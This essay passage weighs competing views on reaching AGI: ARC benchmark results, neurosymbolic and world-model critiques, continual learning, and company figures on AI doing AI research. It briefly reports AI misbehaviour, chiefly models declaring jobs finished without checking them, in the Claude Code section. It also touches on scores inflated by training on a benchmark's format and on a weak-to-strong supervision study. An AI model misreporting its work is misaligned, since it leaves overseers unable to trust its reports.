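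Chollet thinks that deep learning supplies about half of what this takes. A network fits a smooth function to its examples, which suits perception, where similar inputs should usually get similar answers. It works poorly for exact procedures, because one wrong step can ruin the result. For these, Chollet favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. A few examples can be enough, since a short program is unlikely to fit several of them by accident.

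The difficulty is the size of the search. If a simple programming language has 100 operations, there are 100^5, or ten billion, programs of five steps. If a trained network could use the problem to narrow each step to the five most likely operations, only 5^5, or 3,125, programs would remain. In Chollet's design, the network supplies this kind of intuition and the search checks each candidate exactly.

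### An example puzzle

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), dates from 2019. Each puzzle consists of coloured grids no larger than 30 by 30. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a puzzle typically gives two to six examples of an input and its correct output, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new input. The puzzle below, invented for illustration, uses two rules of the kind Cognizant describes. R, G and Y are red, green and yellow cells, and dots are empty cells.

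```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
. . . G     . . . .    . G G G     . . . .    . Y Y .     ?
R R . .  →  . . . .    . . . .  →  . . . .    . Y Y .  →
R . . .     R R . .    R . . .     . . . .    . . . .
. . . .     R . . .    . . . .     . G G G    R . . .
```

After the first example, a solver might think the rule is to keep the red shape, keep the shape on the left, or move a shape down one row. The second example rules out all three. The rule that fits is to delete everything except the largest shape and let it fall to the bottom. The answer to the test is therefore a yellow square in the middle of the two lowest rows.

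No yellow shape appears in the examples, so "the largest shape" has to work as a variable, as x did in the copying task. The rule can be written as a program with two simple steps, which a solver may know separately but has never had to use together. A person usually sees all this within a minute, but a system that only recalled similar grids would have no basis for an answer. The test's weakness is that developers can generate enormous numbers of similar puzzles and train on them, which gives a system skill in the way Chollet warned about.

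### The scores

Ordinary LLMs made almost no headway on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, for five years. In December 2024, a preview version of o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when it used about 172 times as much computing power. Chollet guessed that o3 searched among possible chains of reasoning, written in words, much as program synthesis searches among programs. ARC Prize (2025) ranked the arrival of such systems as important as the invention of the LLM, but added that AGI still needed new ideas.

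ARC Prize launched a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and by May o3 had scored only 3 percent on it. The foundation also runs a yearly competition, partly to draw researchers toward new ideas, in which entries have to run cheaply and offline. The 2025 winner scored 24.03 percent at about 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles for training.

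Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a solver with no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that accounts for the examples, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53 percent on the leaderboard. The two systems apparently solve somewhat different puzzles, which is good evidence for hybrids at that level of performance and cost.

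Large models then overtook them all. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November. On 4 December ARC Prize announced that four teams in its own competition had won the grand prize by passing 85 percent. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the best entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent, and FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) adds that it used open-source AI without internet access.

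ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come with no instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the buttons do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that people solved all 135 games, and that the score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs 100 actions where that player needed 10 therefore earns 1 percent for the level, so blind trial and error is nearly worthless.

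Scores depend heavily on what a model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets the model keep notes. Its alternative, a "provider adapter", also saves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an early dispute over memory, in which OpenAI ran its model with settings similar to the adapter's and got nearly five times the official score. The table shows the leading models' progress on both set-ups.

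| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With reasoning saved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | | The Decoder |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% | The Decoder |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) | ARC Prize |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

Faisal reports that by December Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2 percent. GPT-6 Astra also cost less when it reasoned harder, because it needed fewer moves. On the standard set-up, its medium setting scored 38.6 percent for about $48,000, nearly twice the cost of its best run. In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would exhaust the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. They did so in about two months.

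*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the September result to the software around the model, which engineers call a harness. This is only partly right, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It saves reasoning that the same network produced, so its effect is closer to letting a player remember the last move. Harnesses built for a particular game are different. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness's designers knew and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Chollet makes the same distinction. In July he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer, as long as developers report them and their cost.

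A better reason for doubt is that the newer models may have been trained on puzzles in the benchmark's format. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where its lead over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Marcus described this weakness in 2018, but the evidence here is one test of a model that stronger ones have since overtaken.

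The scoring also only partly fits Chollet's definition. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, so by the test's measure it learned at least as efficiently as people do. But the formula leaves out computing during play and everything the model learned in training, while Chollet's definition counts prior experience. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* partly makes up for this by showing scores against cost.

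### Whether the partner has already arrived

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The leak revealed the harness, the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests and returns the results. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus described one 3,167-line file, largely nested if-then rules with 486 branch points, as "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He also counts any LLM that runs code as partly symbolic, and he declared the whole thing a "massive vindication".

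Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), a November column, cites an estimate by researchers in Abu Dhabi and London that 98.4 percent of Claude Code's leaked code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. But the number of lines is a poor guide to which part does the thinking. The columnist points out that the rules in the expert systems of the 1980s held a specialist's knowledge. In Claude Code the knowledge is in the model, and the harness manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the work. If putting conventional code around a network were enough to make a system neurosymbolic, every neural network in use would be part of one, since ordinary programs have always fed in the data and printed the answers.

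The claim that deep learning needs a non-neural partner is more informative if it specifies what the partner does that a network can't. Marcus did this in 2018, assigning perception to deep learning and inference and abstraction to symbolic systems. When an LLM writes and runs a Python program, the LLM does the abstraction instead, by deciding what program to write, and the Python interpreter executes the steps exactly. This improves accuracy, but a calculator does the same for people without showing that a brain needs a non-neural partner to be intelligent.

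Results from the ARC competition point the same way. Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, let an open LLM write code to explore the games. ARC Prize reported that, at an earlier stage, the team kept the harness light and found that hand-crafted tools hurt the results while better base models helped. GPT-6 Astra went further and turned unfamiliar games into logical rules, using its own shorthand to track what was happening. This supports the idea that general intelligence needs symbol manipulation, but it counts against the idea that networks can't do it themselves, because here a network wrote the symbols and reasoned with them.

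Marcus has a good claim to part of the credit, because the companies do use ordinary software where they need exactness. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for businesses, says rules outside the model corrected faults such as declaring a job finished without checking it. Marcus's larger claim, that abstraction must come from a separate symbolic system, has held up badly. Chollet's view has held up somewhat better, since reasoning models do seem to combine intuition with something like a search through programs. But he expected the search to need separate machinery, and most of it now takes place inside the network's reasoning.

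Neither man has conceded much. In an interview published on 7 November, Marcus said of hybrids that "everyone does it now, but nobody wants to admit it", and blamed the silence on ego and on investors' liking for a simple story. He still sees hybrids as only the first of four steps in a programme he published in 2020, and expects progress on knowledge, reasoning and world models to follow. He now uses the label "neurosymbolic" very broadly. *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams* applies it to a company that LeCun had joined, based on an announcement about reasoning and world models. With a label this broad, his prediction can't be proved wrong, and it gives researchers no guidance on what to build.

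Chollet, who has said that LLMs set AGI back by five to ten years, has kept his definition of AGI but is changing the test. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports ARC Prize's view that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, because its games are closed worlds. This follows from Chollet's definition, which requires the ability to learn any skill, but that definition also means that no single test could satisfy him. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, is meant to measure what ARC Prize calls the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The ability to create new ideas is close to what David Deutsch says machines lack. The test will be hard to grade, because the examiners will have to recognise good answers that none of them has thought of.

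## The position that neural networks are right but language models are wrong

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Steven Byrnes think a neural network can be generally intelligent without the symbolic component that Gary Marcus wants, but not if it gets most of its ability from predicting text. They disagree about what to build instead. LeCun advises researchers to give up reinforcement learning almost entirely, while Sutton helped invent it. Byrnes expects something like it to produce AGI, but hopes nobody builds AGI soon.

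### LeCun and the accumulation of errors

An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible answers as a tree, with the correct ones as a small part of it. Every new token has some probability e of leaving that part. If one slip ruins the answer, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

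P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e at 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of the time. For 1,000 tokens, which is about 750 words, the figure is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. LeCun concluded that LLMs are "doomed" and that nobody can fix this without a major redesign. The result depends heavily on e, however:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
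|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are equally likely at every token, that they are independent of each other, and that the model can never recover from one (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

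In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong. They cite measurements suggesting that only about 9 percent of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, while the rest get easier to predict as the text grows. If only those tokens could be wrong, each with a 1 percent risk, a thousand-token answer would contain 90 of them and be correct 40 percent of the time. But if the share stays at 9 percent, the probability of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, though about eleven times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore suppose that the number of these tokens grows more slowly than the text, and they admit that nobody has yet measured this on a single benchmark.

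The assumption that errors are permanent matters more. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability e at each step, but when it is off track it has a probability r of getting back. In a long answer, slips and repairs eventually balance:

share on track × e = share off track × r

The share of answers on track is therefore r/(r + e). If e is 1 percent and r is 10 percent, it settles at 91 percent, however long the answers get. LeCun could reply that e should count only the errors that the model never repairs. His formula would then hold, but it would no longer show that LLMs are doomed, because e might be tiny.

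The evidence on whether models repair their errors is mixed. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that when researchers planted mistakes in models' reasoning, every model corrected some of them, even those whose developers hadn't advertised this ability. But all except the reasoning model R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, describe how LLMs reliably fix an error in somebody else's text but miss the same error in their own. At Meta, where LeCun then worked, Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025) accepted in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* that errors accumulate, but their remedy was a small change that lets an existing model go back and replace recent tokens.

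Checking from outside works better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had LLMs solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to the model chose each move, and the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote is right with probability

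1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99 percent and k at 4, a step goes wrong about once in 100 million times, so the whole task succeeds about 99 percent of the time. Without voting, the chance of success would be practically zero. This is a good answer to LeCun's formula, but the result is narrower than it sounds because the researchers had already split the task into tiny steps, and most work doesn't come already divided like that.

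Mathematics has an even better checker in Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' report on its verification. By LeCun's formula, a model that made one error per million lines would have had about a one in 24 million chance of writing a proof that long without a mistake. But Lean rejects faulty lines, and the model can try again.

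LeCun has since changed the emphasis of his argument. In the 2024 lecture, he listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among LLMs' weaknesses. In Seoul in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. This claim is more plausible and doesn't depend on the formula.

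### World models

LeCun's alternative starts from a difference between text and video. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is fairly short. Nobody can do the same for the next frame of a video, because there are far too many possible frames. These frames differ mostly in details that are unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

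He therefore wants networks to predict a summary of the future. He calls the design a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, an encoder, turns what the system has observed into a list of numbers, s_x. Another encoder turns what happens next into a list s_y. A predictor network then tries to work out s_y from s_x, the action a that the system takes, and a variable z that stands for whatever the system can't know in advance. Training reduces

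D(s_y, Pred(s_x, a, z))

where D is the distance between the true summary and the predicted one. Since no part of the system has to redraw the picture, the encoders are free to leave out the leaves.

This training can fail if both encoders always output the same numbers, whatever they see, because every prediction is then perfect and the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, he adds terms to the loss that reward summaries for carrying information. One such method requires each number in the summary to vary from example to example, and penalises numbers that vary together. Another term limits how much information z can hold, since otherwise z could contain the answer.

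Once it has a world model, the system can plan. It considers different series of actions, predicts the state each action would lead to, and adds up a cost that measures how far the result is from its goal. It then chooses the series with the lowest cost it can find. LeCun adds fixed costs, which he calls guardrails, meant to rule out dangerous actions. For long tasks he stacks several world models, with the higher ones working in broader terms. On a trip from his New York office to Paris, for instance, the top level plans to reach the airport and catch a plane, and lower levels plan how to get down to the street and hail a taxi. Reinforcement learning has a minor role, correcting the world model or the cost estimates when a plan turns out badly.

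LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. He estimated that the 10 trillion tokens used to train an LLM amount to about 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 10 bytes a second for each of two million optic nerve fibres, has taken in about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes, some fifty times more. But this counts raw data, and most of what the eye receives is nearly the same as what it received a moment earlier. People blind from birth get far less data and are no less intelligent, so the volume of visual data can't be what makes people generally intelligent.

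LLMs may also be able to form world models of their own. In a debate with LeCun, reported by The Decoder, the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, a simple process that produced complex minds. He added that researchers have found circuits for mathematics inside LLMs that nobody programmed. This is a reasonable reply about mathematics, but the circuits are little evidence on whether text can teach a network to handle objects. A direct comparison will have to wait until LeCun's startup, AMI, produces a world model. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reported in March 2026 that he had given no date for the first one.

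### Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who laid the foundations of reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto, objects to what LLMs learn from. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in the world. An agent with a goal can try something and see whether it got closer. In pre-training, an LLM learns what a person would probably write next, not what would happen if it acted. The text is already finished, so the model's predictions can't affect what comes next.

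Sutton argues that predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal, because it changes nothing outside the model. Without a goal, he says, no action is better than any other, and the system can't use its experience to test its beliefs. An LLM in use may get an unexpected reply, but its weights stay the same.

Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* against his view of LLMs. The essay argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power have always eventually beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. LLMs use enormous amounts of computing power, but they also rely on knowledge that people have written down, so Sutton expects systems that collect their own data to overtake them.

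The obvious reply is that LLMs no longer learn only from text. In reinforcement learning with automatic checking, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, many of which are unlike anything a person has written. Sutton has accepted part of this reply. In a 2025 essay with David Silver, then at DeepMind, he praised AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned first from proofs by human mathematicians and then from many more that it produced itself.

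Two parts of his objection still hold. Developers choose the model's goals, mostly ones where a computer can check the result, and the model stops learning when they release it. GPT-6 Astra worked out the aims of unfamiliar games by experimenting in the ARC-AGI-3 test, but its weights did not change as it played.

Another question is whether starting from human text does any harm. The self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier version of AlphaGo that had started from human games, which fits Sutton's view well. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so practice takes only computing time. Nobody can start a million companies to find out which decisions work, and a head start from human knowledge helps much more in that sort of activity.

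### Byrnes and the example of the cortex

Byrnes thinks the human brain runs the right algorithm. His post *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the cortex, the outer part of the brain, as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and repeats across about 100 million similar units. He argues that the whole design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same brain that evolved on the savannah invented farming, science and rockets. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found and that LLMs lack.

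His test for AGI is whether a system could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. He expected that LLMs would never pass, whatever developers added to them, though he said he could be wrong and did not defend the prediction in the post.

Byrnes argues that an LLM gets most of its ability by imitation, because it is trained to predict what a person would write, and it writes what it predicts. This produces impressive abilities quickly, but he thinks they are naturally limited to what people already know. Children don't learn this way. A listener who doesn't understand a remark asks what it means, whereas a pure imitator would say what people usually say next. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, and Byrnes doubts that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would do the same.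 He compares the future system he has in mind to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games from scratch. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it from there to far beyond any human took little extra work.

On this basis, he guesses that training a human-level system from scratch will take about one consumer gaming GPU, a thousandth of the computing that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. Once the new method does anything that looks relevant to AGI, he expects superintelligence to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, spread over two years at most. He thought AGI itself was probably 5 to 25 years away.

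Byrnes expects the amount of research to be small because of the AlphaZero comparison. A system that imitates people can look impressive long before it can think for itself. He expects a system that starts from nothing to look useless until it can learn language and do real intellectual work. By then, he expects, its developers will have overcome the main obstacles. They could improve it by adding neurons, running it faster and making copies that share what they learn. For any remaining problems, they could consult about 100,000 papers on the brain.

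The weakest part of this argument is the inference that a simple design would need only a short search for improvements. LLMs are also simple in outline, yet their training has become about three or four times more efficient each year, according to the estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If a brain-like system needed years of such gains too, 30 person-years would be far too few. Byrnes, who also wrote that piece, says the story of steady gains is somewhat misleading, and that whatever truth it has comes from LLMs' dependence on data and computing power. He added a note saying so to the original post in July 2026. His estimate of the computing power needed depends on his own reading of what the brain computes, and neuroscientists still disagree about what each layer of the cortex does.

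Byrnes also had to explain why nobody had found the core yet if it was so simple and valuable. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. He suggested that a hard problem might have a simple solution that is difficult to find. An LLM has since helped to prove the hypothesis. The example still supports his general point that valuable discoveries can take a long time to make, but it weakens the expectation that LLMs will contribute little to the next one.

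Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to the post by putting the chance at about 3 percent that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end data-centre chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group built powerful AI. If AGI arrived before 2035, he thought it about 65 percent likely that it would basically come from scaling up LLMs, including with reinforcement learning. In his view, new technologies usually appear in a poor version first, and using more computing power tends to produce results sooner than using less of it more cleverly. He also counted the enormous investment in LLMs as modest evidence, by a factor of about two, against a sudden jump from obscurity.

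The 3 percent figure overstates the disagreement between Byrnes and Greenblatt, because Byrnes allowed up to two years and Greenblatt set a limit of two weeks. Greenblatt put the chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress at about 10 percent before AI can fully automate AI research, and 20 percent before the most extreme forms of superintelligence. The two still disagree widely, mostly over whether the cortex holds an algorithm that people could find and run with little computing power.

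By early 2026, Byrnes had changed his wording more than his view. In an interview on the podcast Doom Debates, he withdrew his earlier claim that LLMs would "plateau", since they could keep improving in some ways while never matching people in others. He said he supposed he was surprised by how much they could do. But he contrasted them with the millions of people who, starting with no science and no outside help, invented everything from writing to the world economy. He thinks that millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with no new training data, would not build up knowledge in this way.

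### Continual learning

LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes all call for continual learning, which LeCun describes as persistent memory, Sutton as learning that never stops, and Byrnes as weights that keep changing. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* illustrates its absence with an LLM that doesn't remember what someone explained to it in the previous conversation. Byrnes's example of continual learning is a worker packing groceries who gradually develops a feel for which items go well together.

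Many people who build or follow LLMs agree that this is a serious gap. Patel called it a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes the stakes as billions of human-like minds that can copy and merge everything they learn, which he expected within a decade or two. In November 2026 he said he now expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

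The simplest attempts to close the gap don't change the model's weights. The model writes notes about its work and reads them at the start of the next task, or summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because models are getting better at keeping notes and finding information in long inputs. But the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 tended to treat every note as important, and kept bringing up an irrelevant one about an apple, which Claude ignored.

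Another method is to retrain the model often. A company could collect successful sessions with its programming assistant and add them to the training data for a new version each month. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, from January 2026, accepts that this might produce very powerful programming agents but argues that it is not continual learning. A model shared by millions of users would learn what is common to their work, not the particular habits of one office, as an employee does. Frequent retraining also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a network learned earlier.

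The Japanese company Sakana tried a more direct approach in February 2026. Its system, Doc-to-LoRA, uses a second network trained to predict how the early stages of further training would change an LLM. This network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the LLM, so the training itself doesn't have to be run. Byrnes called the idea cool but denied that it was "real" continual learning. Doc-to-LoRA does at least put new information into weights, which notes can't do, but absorbing a document falls far short of developing a new field over several years.

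Byrnes gave his reason for thinking that notes will never be enough in the discussion of his March 2026 post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Suppose that developers train an LLM on data with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, then put linear algebra textbooks into its prompt and ask it to extend the subject. Byrnes predicts that it will fail. Each time an LLM writes a token, it processes the prompt in a fixed number of layers. It must understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors, and he thinks it would run out of layers. A student has the same difficulty on the first day, but she changes as she studies, so after a few weeks she knows matrices well enough to go on to eigenvectors. An LLM's weights don't change as it reads, so it has to begin again with every token.

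One commenter replied that a model can get around the limit by writing down what its later layers work out, so that its early layers can use the result at the next step. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write the explanations that help it most. Byrnes answered that these notes would only make the textbook longer, and no textbook explains eigenvectors to a complete beginner in one reading. The commenter agreed that existing models would fail the experiment but thought that larger ones might pass. As of March nobody had run it, although it is an unusually clear test of the disagreement.

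The commenter also doubted that AI research requires the ability to learn something like a new branch of mathematics from a book. Models already learn statistics, programming and machine learning in training, and there may be plenty of improvements left to find with those tools alone. If so, LLMs could automate much of the search for better AI without that ability. Byrnes expects them to help only in the way search engines and programming tools do.

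## The case that the present approach is enough, and the evidence on the disputed points

Most people who expect present methods to lead to AGI admit that today's LLMs lack something. They think more computing power and more reinforcement learning will supply much of it, and that LLMs will help researchers find the rest. The last claim matters most, because LLMs could help with this research even if LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes are right about what LLMs are missing.

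### The argument for carrying on

The fullest recent statement by a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. It starts with the length of the software tasks that models can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need for them. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours. Anthropic says that the length now doubles about every four months, where it used to take seven. After t months, a starting length L grows to

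L × 2^(t/4)

so a year multiplies it by eight, and twelve hours becomes 96, or about twelve working days. METR, the organisation that takes these measurements, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the most that its tasks can measure. Anthropic says models complete such tasks "reliably", which is generous, since METR's headline figure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

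Supporters also say that reinforcement learning lets a model learn from the results of its own attempts, which text prediction does not. Better models can then build more automatically checked practice tasks for their successors. On SWE-bench, where a model has to fix a real bug so that the project's own tests pass, scores rose from low single digits to nearly 100 percent in two years. On CORE-Bench, where it has to reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data, they rose from about 20 percent to nearly 100 in fifteen months. A computer can check the answers in both tests, so skeptics too would expect reinforcement learning to work there.

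Anthropic grants that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can teach a model to choose which problems are worth working on. But it says this may not matter much, because ideas as big as the transformer come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude now does well. The gains from such work multiply. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that get more out of the same computing power and that "stack". Ten discoveries worth 20 percent each would together give about a sixfold gain (1.2^10). Anthropic believes that Claude will eventually find such multipliers entirely by itself. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

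All this depends on whether patient testing can find the missing pieces. If continual learning, for example, needs an idea as big as the transformer, many small improvements to today's models might never lead to it. Anthropic accepts that progress could stall for this reason until someone replaces the transformer, but it thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same rising curve.

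### AI's share of AI research

If LLMs are going to discover whatever they lack for general AI, they should already be speeding up AI research. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain because it counts lines of code. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would have without it. Anthropic suspects that this is also too high.

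Its most striking single result comes from a project on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The measure was

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents, designing all their own experiments, recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, however, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

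In September Anthropic tried to capture AI's whole contribution to its research and development in one number, which it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated in more than 90 percent of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. Anthropic calculated these figures from its own records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check them.

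OpenAI's evidence has the same drawback. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met Sam Altman's target of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

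Google DeepMind asked instead whether its models were improving faster, and in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's working code, but people still had to edit about 88 percent of the changes. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent grew from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, against 0.091 before, but this 30 percent increase was not statistically significant. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, solved only about half the tasks in an internal test, and people still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs failed.

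The findings of Anthropic and DeepMind are compatible. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Claude now produces code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, an example of what engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. With s at 80 percent and k at 10, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI could not push the figure above 5. Research also has to wait for training runs, which take just as long however quickly somebody wrote the code.

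How much a productivity gain should speed up progress is disputed. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff working about five times faster would be enough to double it. If so, a true fourfold gain would already have sped up progress a lot, which is a reason to doubt the fourfold figure. Todd's May 2026 review, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

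At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads DeepMind, attributed the company's recent gains to AI helping to build its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The October report, however, had credited more investment and computing power for Argon's good scores. Both could be right, because Google has released stronger models since Argon, but DeepMind's October figures are the better evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing data is insufficient for forecasting automated research, partly because nearly all of it comes from what companies choose to release.

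### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

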